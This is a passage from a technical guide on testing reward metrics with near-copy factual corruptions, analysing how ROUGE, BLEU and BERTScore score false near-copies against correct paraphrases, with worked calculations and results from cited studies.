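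People write better edits, and *BUMP* gives a good idea of the work involved. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk made each of its 889 pairs by changing one thing in a CNN or Daily Mail summary. In most cases, Ma and colleagues told them which of seven types of error to make. Six of the types are wrong actions, wrong people or things, and wrong times or places, each made either with information from the article or with new information. The seventh is a pronoun that refers to the wrong thing. To qualify, a worker had to identify the type of error in at least six of seven examples, and nine people passed.

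The workers earned 50 cents per edit, or about $15 an hour, so each edit took around two minutes and the whole set cost about $445 in wages. The cost was low because the summaries were short and only one detail had to change. Full rewordings of long answers would take far longer. The $445 also excludes the time Ma and colleagues spent checking all the edits themselves.

The checking was necessary because in 16% of the cases where Ma and colleagues had asked for a specific type of error, the worker produced a different one. Most of those edits were still false, so the mismatch matters less for a near-copy test than it did for *BUMP*. Other problems would matter just as much for both, such as the pilot edits in which workers only deleted or added a phrase. The researchers removed those edits and told later workers to keep about the same amount of information, write grammatically and stay plausible.

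Some doubtful items got through anyway. One worker changed "St Louis was hit Tuesday by flash floods" to "St Louis pummeled Tuesday by flash floods", which is ungrammatical and, on its most natural reading, still true. Ma and colleagues corrected the item's error-type label and kept the item.

Workers who could choose any type of error sometimes wrote subtler ones. In a story about a burglary, a worker who was assigned an error type changed "communal elevator shaft" to "communal staircase", and nine of the 12 metrics scored the original higher. A worker who was free to choose changed it to "private elevator shaft", which is false because several businesses used the elevator, and only four metrics scored the original higher. A tester using human workers might let some of them choose the error once the key fact has been chosen.

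Language models can write thousands of versions quickly, but they don't always make the change they were asked for. Deviyani and Diaz asked one to damage the sentence "John said he did not like the cake she baked." It returned "John mentioned he didn't enjoy the cake she made", which is a valid paraphrase. Because their method counts the new sentence as worse, a metric that correctly gave both the same score would be marked wrong. The instructions can also be unsuitable for the test. Those in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) call for two or three factual errors in each answer. That may suit training, but in a near-copy test a reward could miss the key error and still score the answer lower because of another one.

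To avoid most of these problems, a person can pick the key fact and its replacement, a language model can write the full rewordings, and a simple program can make the replacement in both the reference and the rewording. The program can then check that each true version differs from its false version only in the intended word.

Ma and colleagues found that the human-written errors in *BUMP* were harder for metrics to detect than the model-made errors in an earlier dataset, so human-written errors are useful in a demanding test. During training, however, the errors a reward has to catch come from the policy, which is another reason to use models, or at least not to rely on people alone. If the policy is already available, the tester can sample its answers, note which facts it gets wrong, and use those mistakes as replacements.

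### A pipeline with four levels of error

Gharsallah and colleagues automated nearly all the work of writing a paraphrase and their four graded corruptions. Their paper dates from September 2026, but the experiments come from a 2025 workshop version.

A language model first rewrites the correct answer in slightly different words, with instructions to keep every detail. A grammar parser then finds phrases likely to carry facts, such as objects, dates and quantities. It skips the subject of each sentence, because replacing it could change the whole sentence too much. For a similar reason, it drops any phrase that shares an important word with the question.

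The language model ranks the remaining phrases by importance, and the program keeps the top share, for example 80%. The program divides these into four groups, each with a mix of more and less important phrases. The model then falsifies one group at a time, and each new version keeps the errors of the previous one. Its instructions are to replace each phrase with one of the same kind, such as one gas with another, and to avoid obvious synonyms.

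The number of errors therefore rises steadily, but the pipeline doesn't produce one-fact changes. Even the mildest version can contain several errors, and because of the mixing, the fact that answers the question may change at any level or not at all. For a question about when Korea separated into North and South, the first false version changes the length of the Japanese occupation and the parallel that became the border, but the year 1945 doesn't change until the third version.

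They also compared the pipeline's output with human work, which few projects do. For 20 questions, an expert wrote a version for each of the five levels by hand. Two evaluators saw the expert's and the pipeline's versions of each level side by side without knowing which was which. For each pair, the evaluators chose the version that better fitted the intended level, or accepted or rejected both.

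The two paraphrases were nearly always equally good, so the analysis covers the 80 pairs of false versions. A pair counted as +1 if the evaluators preferred the pipeline's version, −1 if they preferred the expert's, and 0 if they had no preference or disagreed. The average was 0.125, slightly in the pipeline's favor. The lower confidence bound was 0.025, above the −0.1 that Gharsallah and colleagues had set in advance as the worst acceptable result, so by this standard the pipeline was no worse than the expert.

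However, the two evaluators agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. They gave the same verdict on 41 of the 80 pairs, and about 36 matches would have occurred by chance, given how often each evaluator chose each option. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, divides the 5 extra matches by the 44 that were possible, which gives 0.113.

Low agreement is partly to be expected if the two sources were equally good, because any preference would then be close to arbitrary. But it could also mean that the evaluators weren't looking closely. One rejected both versions in only three of the 80 pairs and the other never did, even though some of the pipeline's published examples have obvious faults. The evaluators also had no instructions for edits that left the answer's main point unchanged. So the result is weak evidence that the pipeline can imitate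 an expert at this task, and it doesn't establish that any single item has a false key fact.

### Checking each item

Four faults are common enough to need a check of their own.

In some items the changed fact isn't key. Gharsallah and colleagues give the example "Who breaks a tie in the US Senate?" The four false versions change the article of the Constitution, the dates and the number of tie-breaking votes, but all of them still name the vice president. This is probably because the parser's rule protects grammatical subjects, and "the Vice President" is the subject of its sentence. To catch this fault, the tester can show someone the question and the false version, without the reference, and ask what answer they would take away. If their reply is still correct, the item fails. The false diabetes answer passes, because a reader would conclude that the disease attacks the liver.

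An edit can also make the answer contradict itself. In another of their examples, the question is who wrote the text for the song "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair". The mildest false version credits Henry Bishop instead of Stephen Foster, but its next sentence still begins "Foster composed the song". In the edited Independence Day example, Congress adopts the Declaration on August 5 but still votes for independence "two days earlier, on July 2".

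If the false version contradicts itself, a language-model judge could spot the contradiction without comparing the answer with the reference, and the item would then test whether the reward detects inconsistency. The tester should search for every mention of the changed fact, including pronouns and any figures that depend on it. Then someone who hasn't seen the reference should read the false version and look for two statements that can't both be true. If they find a contradiction, the tester can change every mention of the fact and alter the same number of words in the harmless edit. When that takes more than a few words, it is easier to choose a different fact.

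The third fault is a paraphrase that loses a fact. A model might begin its rewording of the diabetes answer with "In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas stops making insulin." That is true, but it omits the immune system, so the paraphrase deserves a lower score. The tester can catch such losses by checking that every paraphrase contains each statement on the list from the second step. Checking each paraphrase for statements that aren't on the list finds added facts. The instructions in *Judging Against the Reference* try to prevent additions by forbidding new names, numbers, dates and places. They are worth copying, but the paraphrases still need to be checked.

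Finally, the replacement may also be true. If a model changed "the immune system destroys the cells" to "white blood cells destroy the cells", the answer would still be correct, because white blood cells are part of the immune system. Similarly, the instructions Gharsallah and colleagues gave their model include a sample text on the ozone layer in which "the biosphere" replaces "the Earth" as the thing it protects. The ozone layer protects both. This problem usually comes from synonyms, broader terms and slightly different numbers. The checker should look up both the original fact and its replacement in a source other than the reference, and reject the item if an expert could reasonably defend the replacement.

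After these checks, two people should label a shuffled set of versions as correct or incorrect without knowing how the tester made each one. This also catches edits that were meant to be harmless but introduced an error. The tester should report the two labelers' agreement as a percentage and as kappa, and drop the items they disagreed on.

A language model can do a first pass at checking the items, but it shouldn't make the final decision, especially if the reward is also a language-model judge. Suppose the judge doesn't recognize that the liver is the wrong organ. If the same model checks the items, it will mark the false version as true, and the tester will throw out the item that would have exposed the judge's mistake. A very strict checker could also reject a true paraphrase for reasons unrelated to the key fact. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*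 uses one that rejects any answer that is vague, incomplete or impossible to verify. Testers should ask the checking model a narrower question, such as whether one particular statement is true.

Some faulty items will survive all this, and they are likely to be among those the reward seems to get wrong. Gharsallah and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, TRUE, whose builders re-examined 80 examples where their three best metrics all disagreed with the human label, and found that the label was wrong in 35. After scoring, a tester should therefore reread the failed items and an equal number of randomly chosen passed items, because correcting only the failures would make the reward look better than it is.

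## Scoring the versions with ROUGE and BLEU

ROUGE and BLEU only count shared words, so a tester can predict the scores of most test items without running a program. A false near-copy gets almost full marks, while a correct rewording gets very few. In most cases, introducing a false fact also lowers the score by exactly as much as a harmless edit of the same size.

### The formulas

Both scores first split each text into tokens, which in the examples below are lowercase words without punctuation. A run of n tokens is an n-gram, so "carbon dioxide" is a 2-gram, or bigram. The overlap between an answer and its reference is the number of n-grams they share, with each n-gram counted at most as many times as it appears in the reference. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) illustrate this limit in *BLEU* with the answer "the the the the the the the". Only two of its seven words count against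 the reference "The cat is on the mat".

ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses bigrams:

precision = overlap ÷ number of n-grams in the answer

recall = overlap ÷ number of n-grams in the reference

ROUGE = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) defined ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as recall alone. Many projects now use the balanced version above, known as F1. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), for example, uses it to score corrections to medical notes. The choice matters because recall doesn't penalize extra text. An answer could repeat the whole reference, then contradict it, and still have a recall of 1.

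ROUGE-L replaces the overlap with the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. It divides this length by each text's word count. Some programs match the texts sentence by sentence instead, so moving whole sentences around does not lower the score.

BLEU combines the precisions for sequences of one to four words, written p1 to p4:

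BLEU = brevity penalty × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty is 1 if the answer is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the reference's length and c is the answer's.

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to compare translation systems, and they say in a footnote that it only needs to match human judgment when averaged over a test set. In their example, a system loses credit for writing "East Asian economy" because all the references have "economy of East Asia". Over many sentences, such mismatches affect all systems about equally. But when a reward ranks a few answers to one question, which Böhm and colleagues found harder than comparing systems, one mismatch can decide the order.

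### One false word in a hundred

Suppose a reference has 100 words and no repeated sequences. It contains 99 bigrams, 98 three-word sequences and 97 four-word sequences. The one-fact change replaces one word near the middle, and that word belonged to two of the bigrams, three of the three-word sequences and four of the four-word sequences. The scores are therefore:

ROUGE-1 = 99/100 = 0.990

ROUGE-2 = 97/99 = 0.980

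ROUGE-L = 99/100 = 0.990

BLEU = (99/100 × 97/99 × 95/98 × 93/97)^(1/4) = 0.974

The matched harmless edit also replaces one word near the middle, so it breaks the same number of sequences. The formulas don't depend on what the new word means, so the harmless edit gets the same four scores as the false fact, and the two tie exactly in the first comparison of the near-copy test.

Now suppose a light paraphrase replaces 15 words with synonyms, spaced far enough apart that no four-word sequence contains two of them. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L fall to 0.85 and ROUGE-2 falls to 69/99, or 0.70. BLEU falls furthest:

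BLEU = (85/100 × 69/99 × 53/98 × 37/97)^(1/4) = 0.59

The false near-copy scores 0.14 higher than this correct paraphrase on ROUGE-1 and 0.38 higher on BLEU. Even with two changes instead of 15, the paraphrase would score lower, because the false version has only one.

### Longer answers, smaller penalties

For a reference of n words, one false word lowers ROUGE-1 by exactly 1/n. BLEU's precision for k-word sequences falls from 1 to 1 − k/(n − k + 1). In a long text, this is close to 1 − k/n, and its logarithm is about −k/n. BLEU averages the logarithms for k = 1 to 4, so the score falls by about (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/(4n), or 2.5/n.

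| Length of reference | Loss on ROUGE-1 | Loss on BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 0.050 | 0.142 |
| 100 words | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| 500 words | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 words | 0.001 | 0.0025 |

The penalty depends on the length of the answer and the number of words changed, and the seriousness of the error has no effect. A wrong dose in a 1,000-word answer about a medicine costs a thousandth of the ROUGE-1 score. GRPO's rescaling could magnify even that gap if the answers in a group were otherwise identical. But real answers differ in hundreds of words, and each of those differences can move the score as much as the wrong dose does. (A reward that checks only a few key phrases avoids this dilution.)

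Gharsallah and colleagues did not score their 76-word Independence Day answer with ROUGE, but it is a good example. Changing "British rule" to "Spanish rule", the error that matters for the question, lowers ROUGE-1 by 1/76, or 0.013. The harmless slip from "July 4" to "August 5" lowers it twice as much because it changes two words. Their most corrupted version, which combines all the planted errors, including "Spanish rule", still has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.82.

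### Scores for the bread answer

The bread reference has only 30 words, so each error lowers the scores more than it would in a real long-form answer. The table includes the unreadable version that ends in fragments.

| Version | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One-fact change | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Matched harmless edit | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
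| Unreadable version | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Light paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Full rewording | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Reworded one-fact change | 0.19 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

Even in this short text, the false near-copy scores more than four times as high on ROUGE-1 as the correct rewording. The unreadable version also scores higher than both correct paraphrases on every metric.

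The last two rows are the comparison closest to training, and here the true answer beats the false one on all three ROUGE scores. It does so because it contains "dioxide", which is also in the reference, while "monoxide" isn't. This helps whenever a fact has only one usual name, as many people, places and numbers do. But the advantage is only one word, so if the true rewording said "CO2" instead of "carbon dioxide", its ROUGE-1 score would drop to 0.15, below the 0.19 of the answer that says carbon monoxide.

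BLEU gives both rewordings zero because neither shares a three-word sequence with the reference, and one zero in the product makes the whole score zero. Papineni and colleagues expected this to be extremely rare because they were computing BLEU over whole test sets. Zeros are much more common when answers are scored one at a time, although long answers usually share at least one four-word sequence with the reference by chance. Many programs avoid zeros by adding a small amount to the counts, which is called smoothing. With one common method, which adds one to the numerator and denominator of p2, p3 and p4, the true rewording scores 0.062 and the false one 0.050. The tester should therefore use the same program and settings as the training run.

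The BLEU ranking also depends on how the program tokenizes punctuation. If it treats punctuation marks as tokens, as many BLEU programs do, the extra full stops in the unreadable version break up its sequences. Its score falls to 0.62, below the light paraphrase, which rises to 0.72. The unreadable version still scores higher than the full rewording.

### When the false fact and the harmless edit cost different amounts

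The tie between the two edits depends on the position of the changed words. Changing a word in the middle of the text lowers BLEU by about 2.5/n, but changing the first or last word lowers it by only about 1/n, because that word belongs to just one sequence of each length. Changing two neighboring words lowers it by about 3.5/n, while changing two separate words lowers it by 5/n. If the false edit is a two-word name in the middle of a paragraph, the harmless edit should also replace two neighboring words in the middle of a paragraph. Otherwise, position alone could make the false version score lower or higher than the harmless one, and the difference could be mistaken for an effect of the error.

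Stemming, an option in Lin's ROUGE package, can also break the tie. It strips word endings, so "rises" and "rising" count as the same word. A harmless edit that changes only an ending then leaves the score unchanged, while a wrong name still lowers it by 1/n. But some errors also leave the score unchanged. If surgeons removed a patient's "kidney" in the reference and "kidneys" in the false version, the two words have the same stem and ROUGE doesn't fall.

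Another option drops very common words before counting. Many lists of such words include "not", so an answer and its exact opposite can get the same score. Even with every word counted, adding "not" to make a statement false lowers the score only slightly, because all the reference's words are still there. In a 100-word answer, it lowers ROUGE-1 from 1 to 0.995, half the drop from replacing a word, and it doesn't lower recall.

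Repeated phrases cause trouble mainly when an error swaps two items. Suppose a 100-word reference includes the sentence "Adults received 40 mg and children received 20 mg", and the false version exchanges the two numbers. The false version keeps every word and every bigram, because "received" comes before both numbers and "mg" comes after both. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 therefore stay at 1.00, although the children's dose has doubled. BLEU falls to 0.97 because some of the longer sequences change. A harmless edit that replaces two non-adjacent words would score lower on all three metrics, with 0.98 on ROUGE-1, 0.96 on ROUGE-2 and 0.95 on BLEU. ROUGE-L, by contrast, falls to 0.98 for both edits, because the swap puts the two numbers out of order.

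Finally, a reference may state the same fact several times. In the 103-word diabetes answer, replacing all four mentions of "insulin" with another hormone lowers ROUGE-1 by 0.039, while placing the disease in the liver lowers it by 0.010. Both errors ruin the answer, and the first lowers the score more only because it changes more words. A harmless four-word edit would also lower the score by 0.039.

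### What experiments have found

Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, measured how much different words contribute to these scores. They used COCO, a collection of images with five human captions each, and scored one caption against the other four. Then they replaced every instance of a chosen word with a meaningless "unknown" token. Both scores run from 0 to 100 here.

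| Word removed | Share of all words | Loss on BLEU | Loss on ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | 0.61% | 0.42 | 0.4 |
| man | 1.21% | 0.84 | 0.8 |
| a | 16.7% | 10.75 | 12.6 |

Removing "a" lowered BLEU about 25 times as much as removing "people", even though a caption without its articles is still easy to understand. But "a" is also about 27 times as common. For each 1% of words removed, BLEU fell by 0.69 points for "people" and 0.64 for "a". The drop per word is therefore nearly the same, much as the formulas predict for a near-copy.

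When Caglayan and colleagues instead removed random content words until they had also changed 16.7% of the text, BLEU fell by only 6.32 points and ROUGE-L by 5.7. Losing the words that carry most of the meaning lowered the scores less than losing the articles did, probably because the other captions often didn't contain those words, so the words had added less to the scores.

Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, planted errors in 500 reference summaries from each of three datasets. A program swapped names or pronouns in some versions, and in others made different changes, such as negating verbs or replacing adjectives with their opposites. It aimed for up to one, two or three errors per summary. With the second kind of error, ROUGE-1 on one-sentence summaries of BBC news rose from 10.61 with no errors to 10.76, 10.86 and 10.92 as errors were added, and ROUGE-L rose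 from 9.32 to 9.55. On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, both scores rose by 0.05 points or less.

The other results were better for ROUGE. Wrong names and pronouns lowered ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L on all three datasets. On the third, which consists of conversation summaries, the other kind of error lowered them too. ROUGE-2 never rose above its error-free level.

A near-copy test can't reproduce the rise in scores, because Gabriel and colleagues compared each summary with the source article instead of the original summary. Negating a verb adds words like "did not", which a long article is likely to contain, so the false summary can gain credit. A near-copy test compares each version with the reference, so an exact copy already has the maximum score. The experiment does show that a false statement can score higher than a true one if the answer and the comparison text differ greatly in length.

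*GO FIGURE* probably also understates the effect of adding the full number of errors, because the program couldn't alter every summary. When limited to one error of the second kind, it changed only 48% of the BBC summaries.

*Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) is closer to a near-copy test. A language model made every sentence of the reference summaries false by replacing as few words as possible. ROUGE-L barely fell, even though each text had many more errors than a one-fact change would introduce. The experiment had no harmless edits for comparison.

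In *From Table to Cell* (2026), an AI system answered questions about tables, and a language model judged whether each answer was correct. Of 185 answers, 81 (44%) were judged correct but scored below 0.05 on BLEU. The rate would probably be lower for full-length answers, because the system produced fragments for a later step to turn into complete sentences. BLEU's brevity penalty lowers the scores of short fragments, in addition to any loss from their wording.

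Correct answers that are much longer than the reference have the opposite problem and score too low. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives the example "When was *Pride and Prejudice* written?", whose reference answer is "1813". A correct 12-word reply that also names Jane Austen has a ROUGE-L score of 2/13, or 0.15. This was the most common kind of ROUGE error in the study, and answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, the study's threshold for a correct answer. Long references reduce the problem but don't remove it, since a 300-word answer that contains a 100-word reference in full can score at most 0.5.

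There is also evidence in favor of these scores. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025) tests models on long answers in conversations, and the models with better factual accuracy tended to have higher ROUGE-L and BLEU scores. That makes sense, since a model that knows the right names and numbers will share more words with the reference. But this compares whole models, not two answers to the same question, and several models trained to reason step by step scored lower on word overlap than their factual accuracy would suggest.

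### Answers that don't address the question

*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) shows that text that doesn't answer the question at all can get a competitive ROUGE-L score. The paper uses ELI5, a collection of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each question has about 12 human answers, and a system's score is its best match with any of them. The table shows scores out of 100 on the validation set.

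| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, an earlier question-answering system | 16.1 |
| A random answer to some other question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another earlier system | 18.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer, scored against the others | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' own system | 24.4 |

A copy of the question scores well because the human answers often repeat its names and terms, and five copies score better because longer texts tend to score higher. The random answer contains nothing useful about the topic, but it shares common words and a general style with the human answers. In one printed example, an unrelated answer about fast lanes and slow lanes scored 19.4 on a question about protecting electronics from solar flares, while a human answer to that question scored 18.6.

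Krishna and colleagues' system had the best score on the public leaderboard, ahead of the human answers. When volunteers compared its answers with the longest human ones, they preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time. The volunteers often lacked the expertise to check technical facts, so their preferences are evidence about overall quality more than accuracy. They noticed that one answer in a pair often started well and then went off topic.

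ELI5 is an unusually hard case for word overlap, because a question such as "What causes traffic?" has many good answers with little in common. For narrow factual questions, a random answer would probably score further below a correct one. A tester can easily check this by including a copy of the question and an answer to a different question in the test set. Neither contains the key facts, so both should score far below a correct rewording.

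### Adding more references

A common way to address these problems is to use several references for each question, so that a correct answer has more chances to match. Lin's ROUGE package scores the answer against each reference and keeps the highest score. BLEU counts an n-gram as a match if it appears in any reference, up to the most times it appears in any single reference.

Extra references raise the scores of correct rewordings. Papineni and colleagues gave a human translator's work a BLEU score of 0.257 against two references and 0.347 against four. For the bread question, a second reference could be "Dough rises because yeast eats its sugar and produces carbon dioxide, and an elastic web of gluten traps the gas." The full rewording shares 15 words with this reference, and its ROUGE-1 score rises from 0.22 to 0.68.

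The false near-copy still scores higher than the rewording. It differs from the first reference by one word, which gives it a score of 0.97, and taking the best result over several references can't lower that. The rewording would score higher only if one of the references were almost identical to it, and people rarely write answers that similar. On ELI5, even the two most similar human answers to a question had an average ROUGE-L score of only 26.2 out of 100. Some of that low overlap may be deliberate, because Reddit users can see earlier answers and may try to add something new.

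Caglayan and colleagues found similarly low scores for captions, where there is less to disagree about. They used a dataset with ten English captions for each video and scored each caption against the other nine. Even with nine references, correct human captions averaged a BLEU score of 24.1 out of 100, lower than the 30.6 of a trained captioning system.

Adding references also doesn't increase the penalty for a false number. Suppose four references all give 1922 as the year when doctors first treated a patient with insulin, and a near-copy of one of them has 1952. A reader would take the agreement between the four as strong evidence that 1952 is wrong. ROUGE still uses the best match, so the loss is 1/n, and BLEU loses about 2.5/n, both the same as with one reference. If one of the references mentions 1952 in another context, the BLEU loss shrinks to about 2.25/n, because 1952 now counts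 as a single-word match.

The same thing happens in practice with the COCO captions. When Caglayan and colleagues changed every "woman" to "man" and scored the changed captions against four references, BLEU fell only from 19.96 to 19.63 and ROUGE-L from 47.4 to 47.0.

Averaging over the references is better for this purpose than taking the best match. If all four references contain "1922", changing it loses a match in every one of them, and the average ROUGE-1 score falls by 1/n. If only one reference contains the word "physicians", replacing it with a synonym loses a match in that reference alone, and the average falls by 1/(4n). The false number lowers the average four times as much as the harmless edit. This works only if the references write the fact the same way and word everything else differently. In a 500-word answer, the penalty for the false number is still only 0.002.

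## Scoring the versions with embedding similarity

Word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU count "physicians" and "doctors" as different words. Embedding models give them nearby vectors, so a correct rewording usually lowers an embedding similarity score much less than it lowers a ROUGE or BLEU score. But these models also tend to give "dioxide" and "monoxide" nearby vectors, so a false fact can lower the score as little as a harmless synonym does.

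### How BERTScore compares two texts

BERTScore passes the answer and the reference separately through a neural network such as BERT or RoBERTa. The network splits each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a vector for each one. A token's vector also depends on the text around it, so "cells" gets different vectors in sentences about the pancreas and about a prison.

The program compares two vectors, a and b, by cosine similarity:

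cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a · b means multiplying the vectors' matching entries and adding up the results. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

For each token in the answer, the program finds the most similar token in the reference, then averages these similarities to get precision. To get recall, it does the same for each reference token, searching for matches in the answer. The usual output is F1, which combines precision and recall by the same formula as ROUGE.

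A synonym therefore gets most of the credit for the word it replaces, but a wrong word can too. Suppose we replace one token in an exact copy of n tokens, and the new token's similarity to its best match is s. If all the other vectors stay the same, the score falls by about (1 − s)/n, compared with 1/n on ROUGE-1. In practice, the neighboring vectors also shift a little, which lowers the score further.

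If s is 0.9 for every replaced word in a 100-token reference, a light paraphrase with 15 synonyms scores 0.985 and a near-copy with one false word scores 0.999. (The 0.9 is made up, and real values vary by word and network.) On ROUGE-1 they would score 0.85 and 0.99. BERTScore cuts the penalty for paraphrasing to a tenth of ROUGE-1's, but the false near-copy still scores higher because fewer of its words have changed. BERTScore would penalize the false word more than a synonym only if the false word had a lower s, and nothing in the method guarantees that.

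Swapped items are even harder to detect. If the doses for adults and children are swapped, every token still has an identical token in the reference, so the score can drop only because context changes the tokens' vectors.

Two common settings change BERTScores. One gives rare words more weight, which increases the penalty for a wrong name but also for an unusual synonym. The other stretches the scores over a wider range, because raw BERTScores tend to bunch near the top. This makes them easier to read, but GRPO's normalization cancels it out because the change is linear.

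### How a whole-text embedding compares them

A whole-text embedding model reduces each answer to a single vector, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the answer's vector and the reference's. A model's vectors are the same size for a phrase as for a page, and they range from 384 to 4,096 numbers across the 24 models in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026). Developers usually train these models contrastively, which means adjusting the network so that similar texts get closer vectors than dissimilar ones. This makes the vectors good at capturing a text's topic and general meaning, so a full rewording can score well even if it shares few words with the reference.

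Many models produce the vector by averaging the vectors of all the tokens, and the average dilutes any single word. Let m be the average for an n-token text, and let d be the change in one token's vector. The new average is m + d/n. If d is at right angles to m, the cosine similarity between the old and new averages is approximately:

1 − |d|² ÷ (2n²|m|²)

If d is as long as m and the text has 100 tokens, the similarity falls by only 0.00005. Doubling the text's length cuts this loss to a quarter, whereas it would only halve the loss on ROUGE-1. Real losses are larger than this formula gives, because changing a word also changes the other tokens' vectors.

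A tiny drop in score doesn't by itself disqualify the reward, since GRPO rescales the scores and the effect of a harmless edit is diluted in the same way. But each changed word adds to the drop. If the changes shift the embedding in unrelated directions, 15 synonyms lower the score about 15 times as much as one false word of similar effect. This helps explain why the embedding model in Adeola's test rated the false near-copy above the faithful rewrite in almost every triplet.

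Other models use the last token's vector instead of an average, which can make the position of an error very important. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, found an extreme case in MAUVE. This metric also represents each text by its last token's vector, and it compares a set of machine-written texts with a set of human-written ones. The researchers replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones in each of 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens.

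| Position of the random tokens | Change in score with GPT-2 vectors | Change in score with RoBERTa vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −1.3% | −96.1% |
| Middle | −6.5% | −89.7% |
| End | −99.4% | −96.3% |

When MAUVE used GPT-2 vectors, its score barely changed if the text began with nonsense. He et al. found that GPT-2 attends mostly to nearby tokens, so its last vector contains little information about the opening. This result may not apply to similarity rewards, which score one answer at a time instead of a whole set, or to newer models, which may carry information further. Still, a tester whose embedding model uses the last token's vector should place errors early in some answers and late in others.

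Length limits can cause the opposite problem. BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 512 tokens, and common software drops the rest without an error message. A false fact on the second page of an answer may then not lower the score at all. The tester should look up the limit and, if the training answers are long enough, include at least one error beyond it.

### Why a wrong word can look right

BERT and RoBERTa learn by predicting hidden words in text. In "Before ____, when doctors in Toronto first treated a patient with insulin", both 1922 and 1952 fit the grammar and the topic. "Pancreas" and "liver" likewise both fit in many sentences about organs. Words that fit the same gaps tend to get similar vectors, which is also why "doctors" and "physicians" are close together. This training therefore does not cleanly separate synonyms from words for different things of the same kind.

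Negation is slightly different because adding "not" leaves every other word in place. The word is also common in texts on every subject, so it carries almost no information about the topic. The network can represent the reversed meaning only by changing the vectors of the surrounding words.

A correct rewording should usually keep the one-word advantage it has over a false one on ROUGE. The advantage is probably smaller with embedding similarity, because "monoxide" gets partial credit for resembling "dioxide". But ordinary differences in wording also lower the score less, so we can't tell from the formulas which reward is better at this comparison and would need experiments to find out.

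### BERTScore in stress tests

Most of the tests by He and colleagues work like a partial near-copy test. In their translation data, each German sentence has two human English translations. They score the first translation against the second, then damage the first one and score it again. A metric passes if its average score keeps falling as the damage increases. They designed 18 kinds of damage, including negating sentences and swapping names, and ran most of them on both translations and news summaries.

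BERTScore passed most of the tests, and no metric in the study failed the negation test. These results are encouraging for embedding rewards, but the tests had no matched harmless edits, so a pass doesn't show whether the score changed because of the error or only because the text was edited.

BERTScore's main failure was on truncated summaries. As He and colleagues cut more tokens from the end, its recall fell but its precision rose, so F1 didn't fall steadily. They suspect that summaries of the same article are most alike at the beginning, so that cutting the end removes the tokens with the worst matches. They suggest giving recall more weight. Recall alone would be a poor reward, though, because in the same study it failed a test in which the "summary" was a copy of the source.

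Every metric passed the truncation test on the single-sentence translations, where the two versions mostly differed by only a few tokens. He et al. think this similarity made the missing information easier to detect. If they are right, a reward that detects a fault in a near-copy may miss the same fault in a reworded answer.

They also built a program to search for BERTScore's weak points. At each step, it tries deleting or replacing each token of a translation in turn. RoBERTa supplies the replacements, eight words it predicts for the gap and eight with nearby vectors. The program keeps whichever change leaves BERTScore highest, and repeats this until it has changed enough of the text.

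One of the resulting edits changed "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" and raised BERTScore by 0.28%. Other edits changed "He" to "They" (+0.17%) and "This" to "These" (+0.52%). The comparison text was presumably the second translation, because an exact copy would already have had the top score.

An automated search selected these examples because BERTScore scored them highly, so they don't show how often BERTScore fails to penalize a wrong number. When He and colleagues turned the patterns into general rules, such as switching pronouns, and applied them to all the translations, the effect did not generalize. The "eight coworkers" example still shows that a false number can sometimes raise the score of a sentence whose wording differs from the reference, as wording normally does in training.

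### Sixty pairs of user stories

In *Reverse Engineering User Stories from Code using Large Language Models*, Ouf, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a small test to choose a similarity score. A user story is a short statement of what someone wants from a piece of software and why. They wrote 60 pairs of stories in three groups of 20.

Pairs in the first group differ by a few words but keep the same meaning, as when "sum two large numbers" becomes "add two significant numbers". Pairs in the second group are paraphrases that change about half the words. Pairs in the third group have completely different meanings, such as "encrypted storage for document security" versus "compression for storage reduction". The table shows average scores out of 100, with three networks for BERTScore.

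| Score | Minimal change, same meaning | Half the words changed, same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, BERT-base | 97 | 85 | 60 |
| BERTScore, RoBERTa-large | 99 | 96 | 81 |
| BERTScore, DeBERTa-large | 97 | 90 | 84 |
| BLEU | 90 | 65 | 56 |
| ROUGE-L | 89 | 55 | 50 |

BERTScore falls much less than ROUGE-L when an answer is paraphrased. Going from a minimal change to a heavy paraphrase lowers ROUGE-L by 34 points, but BERTScore by only 3 to 12. Going from a heavy paraphrase to a completely different meaning lowers ROUGE-L by only 5 more points.

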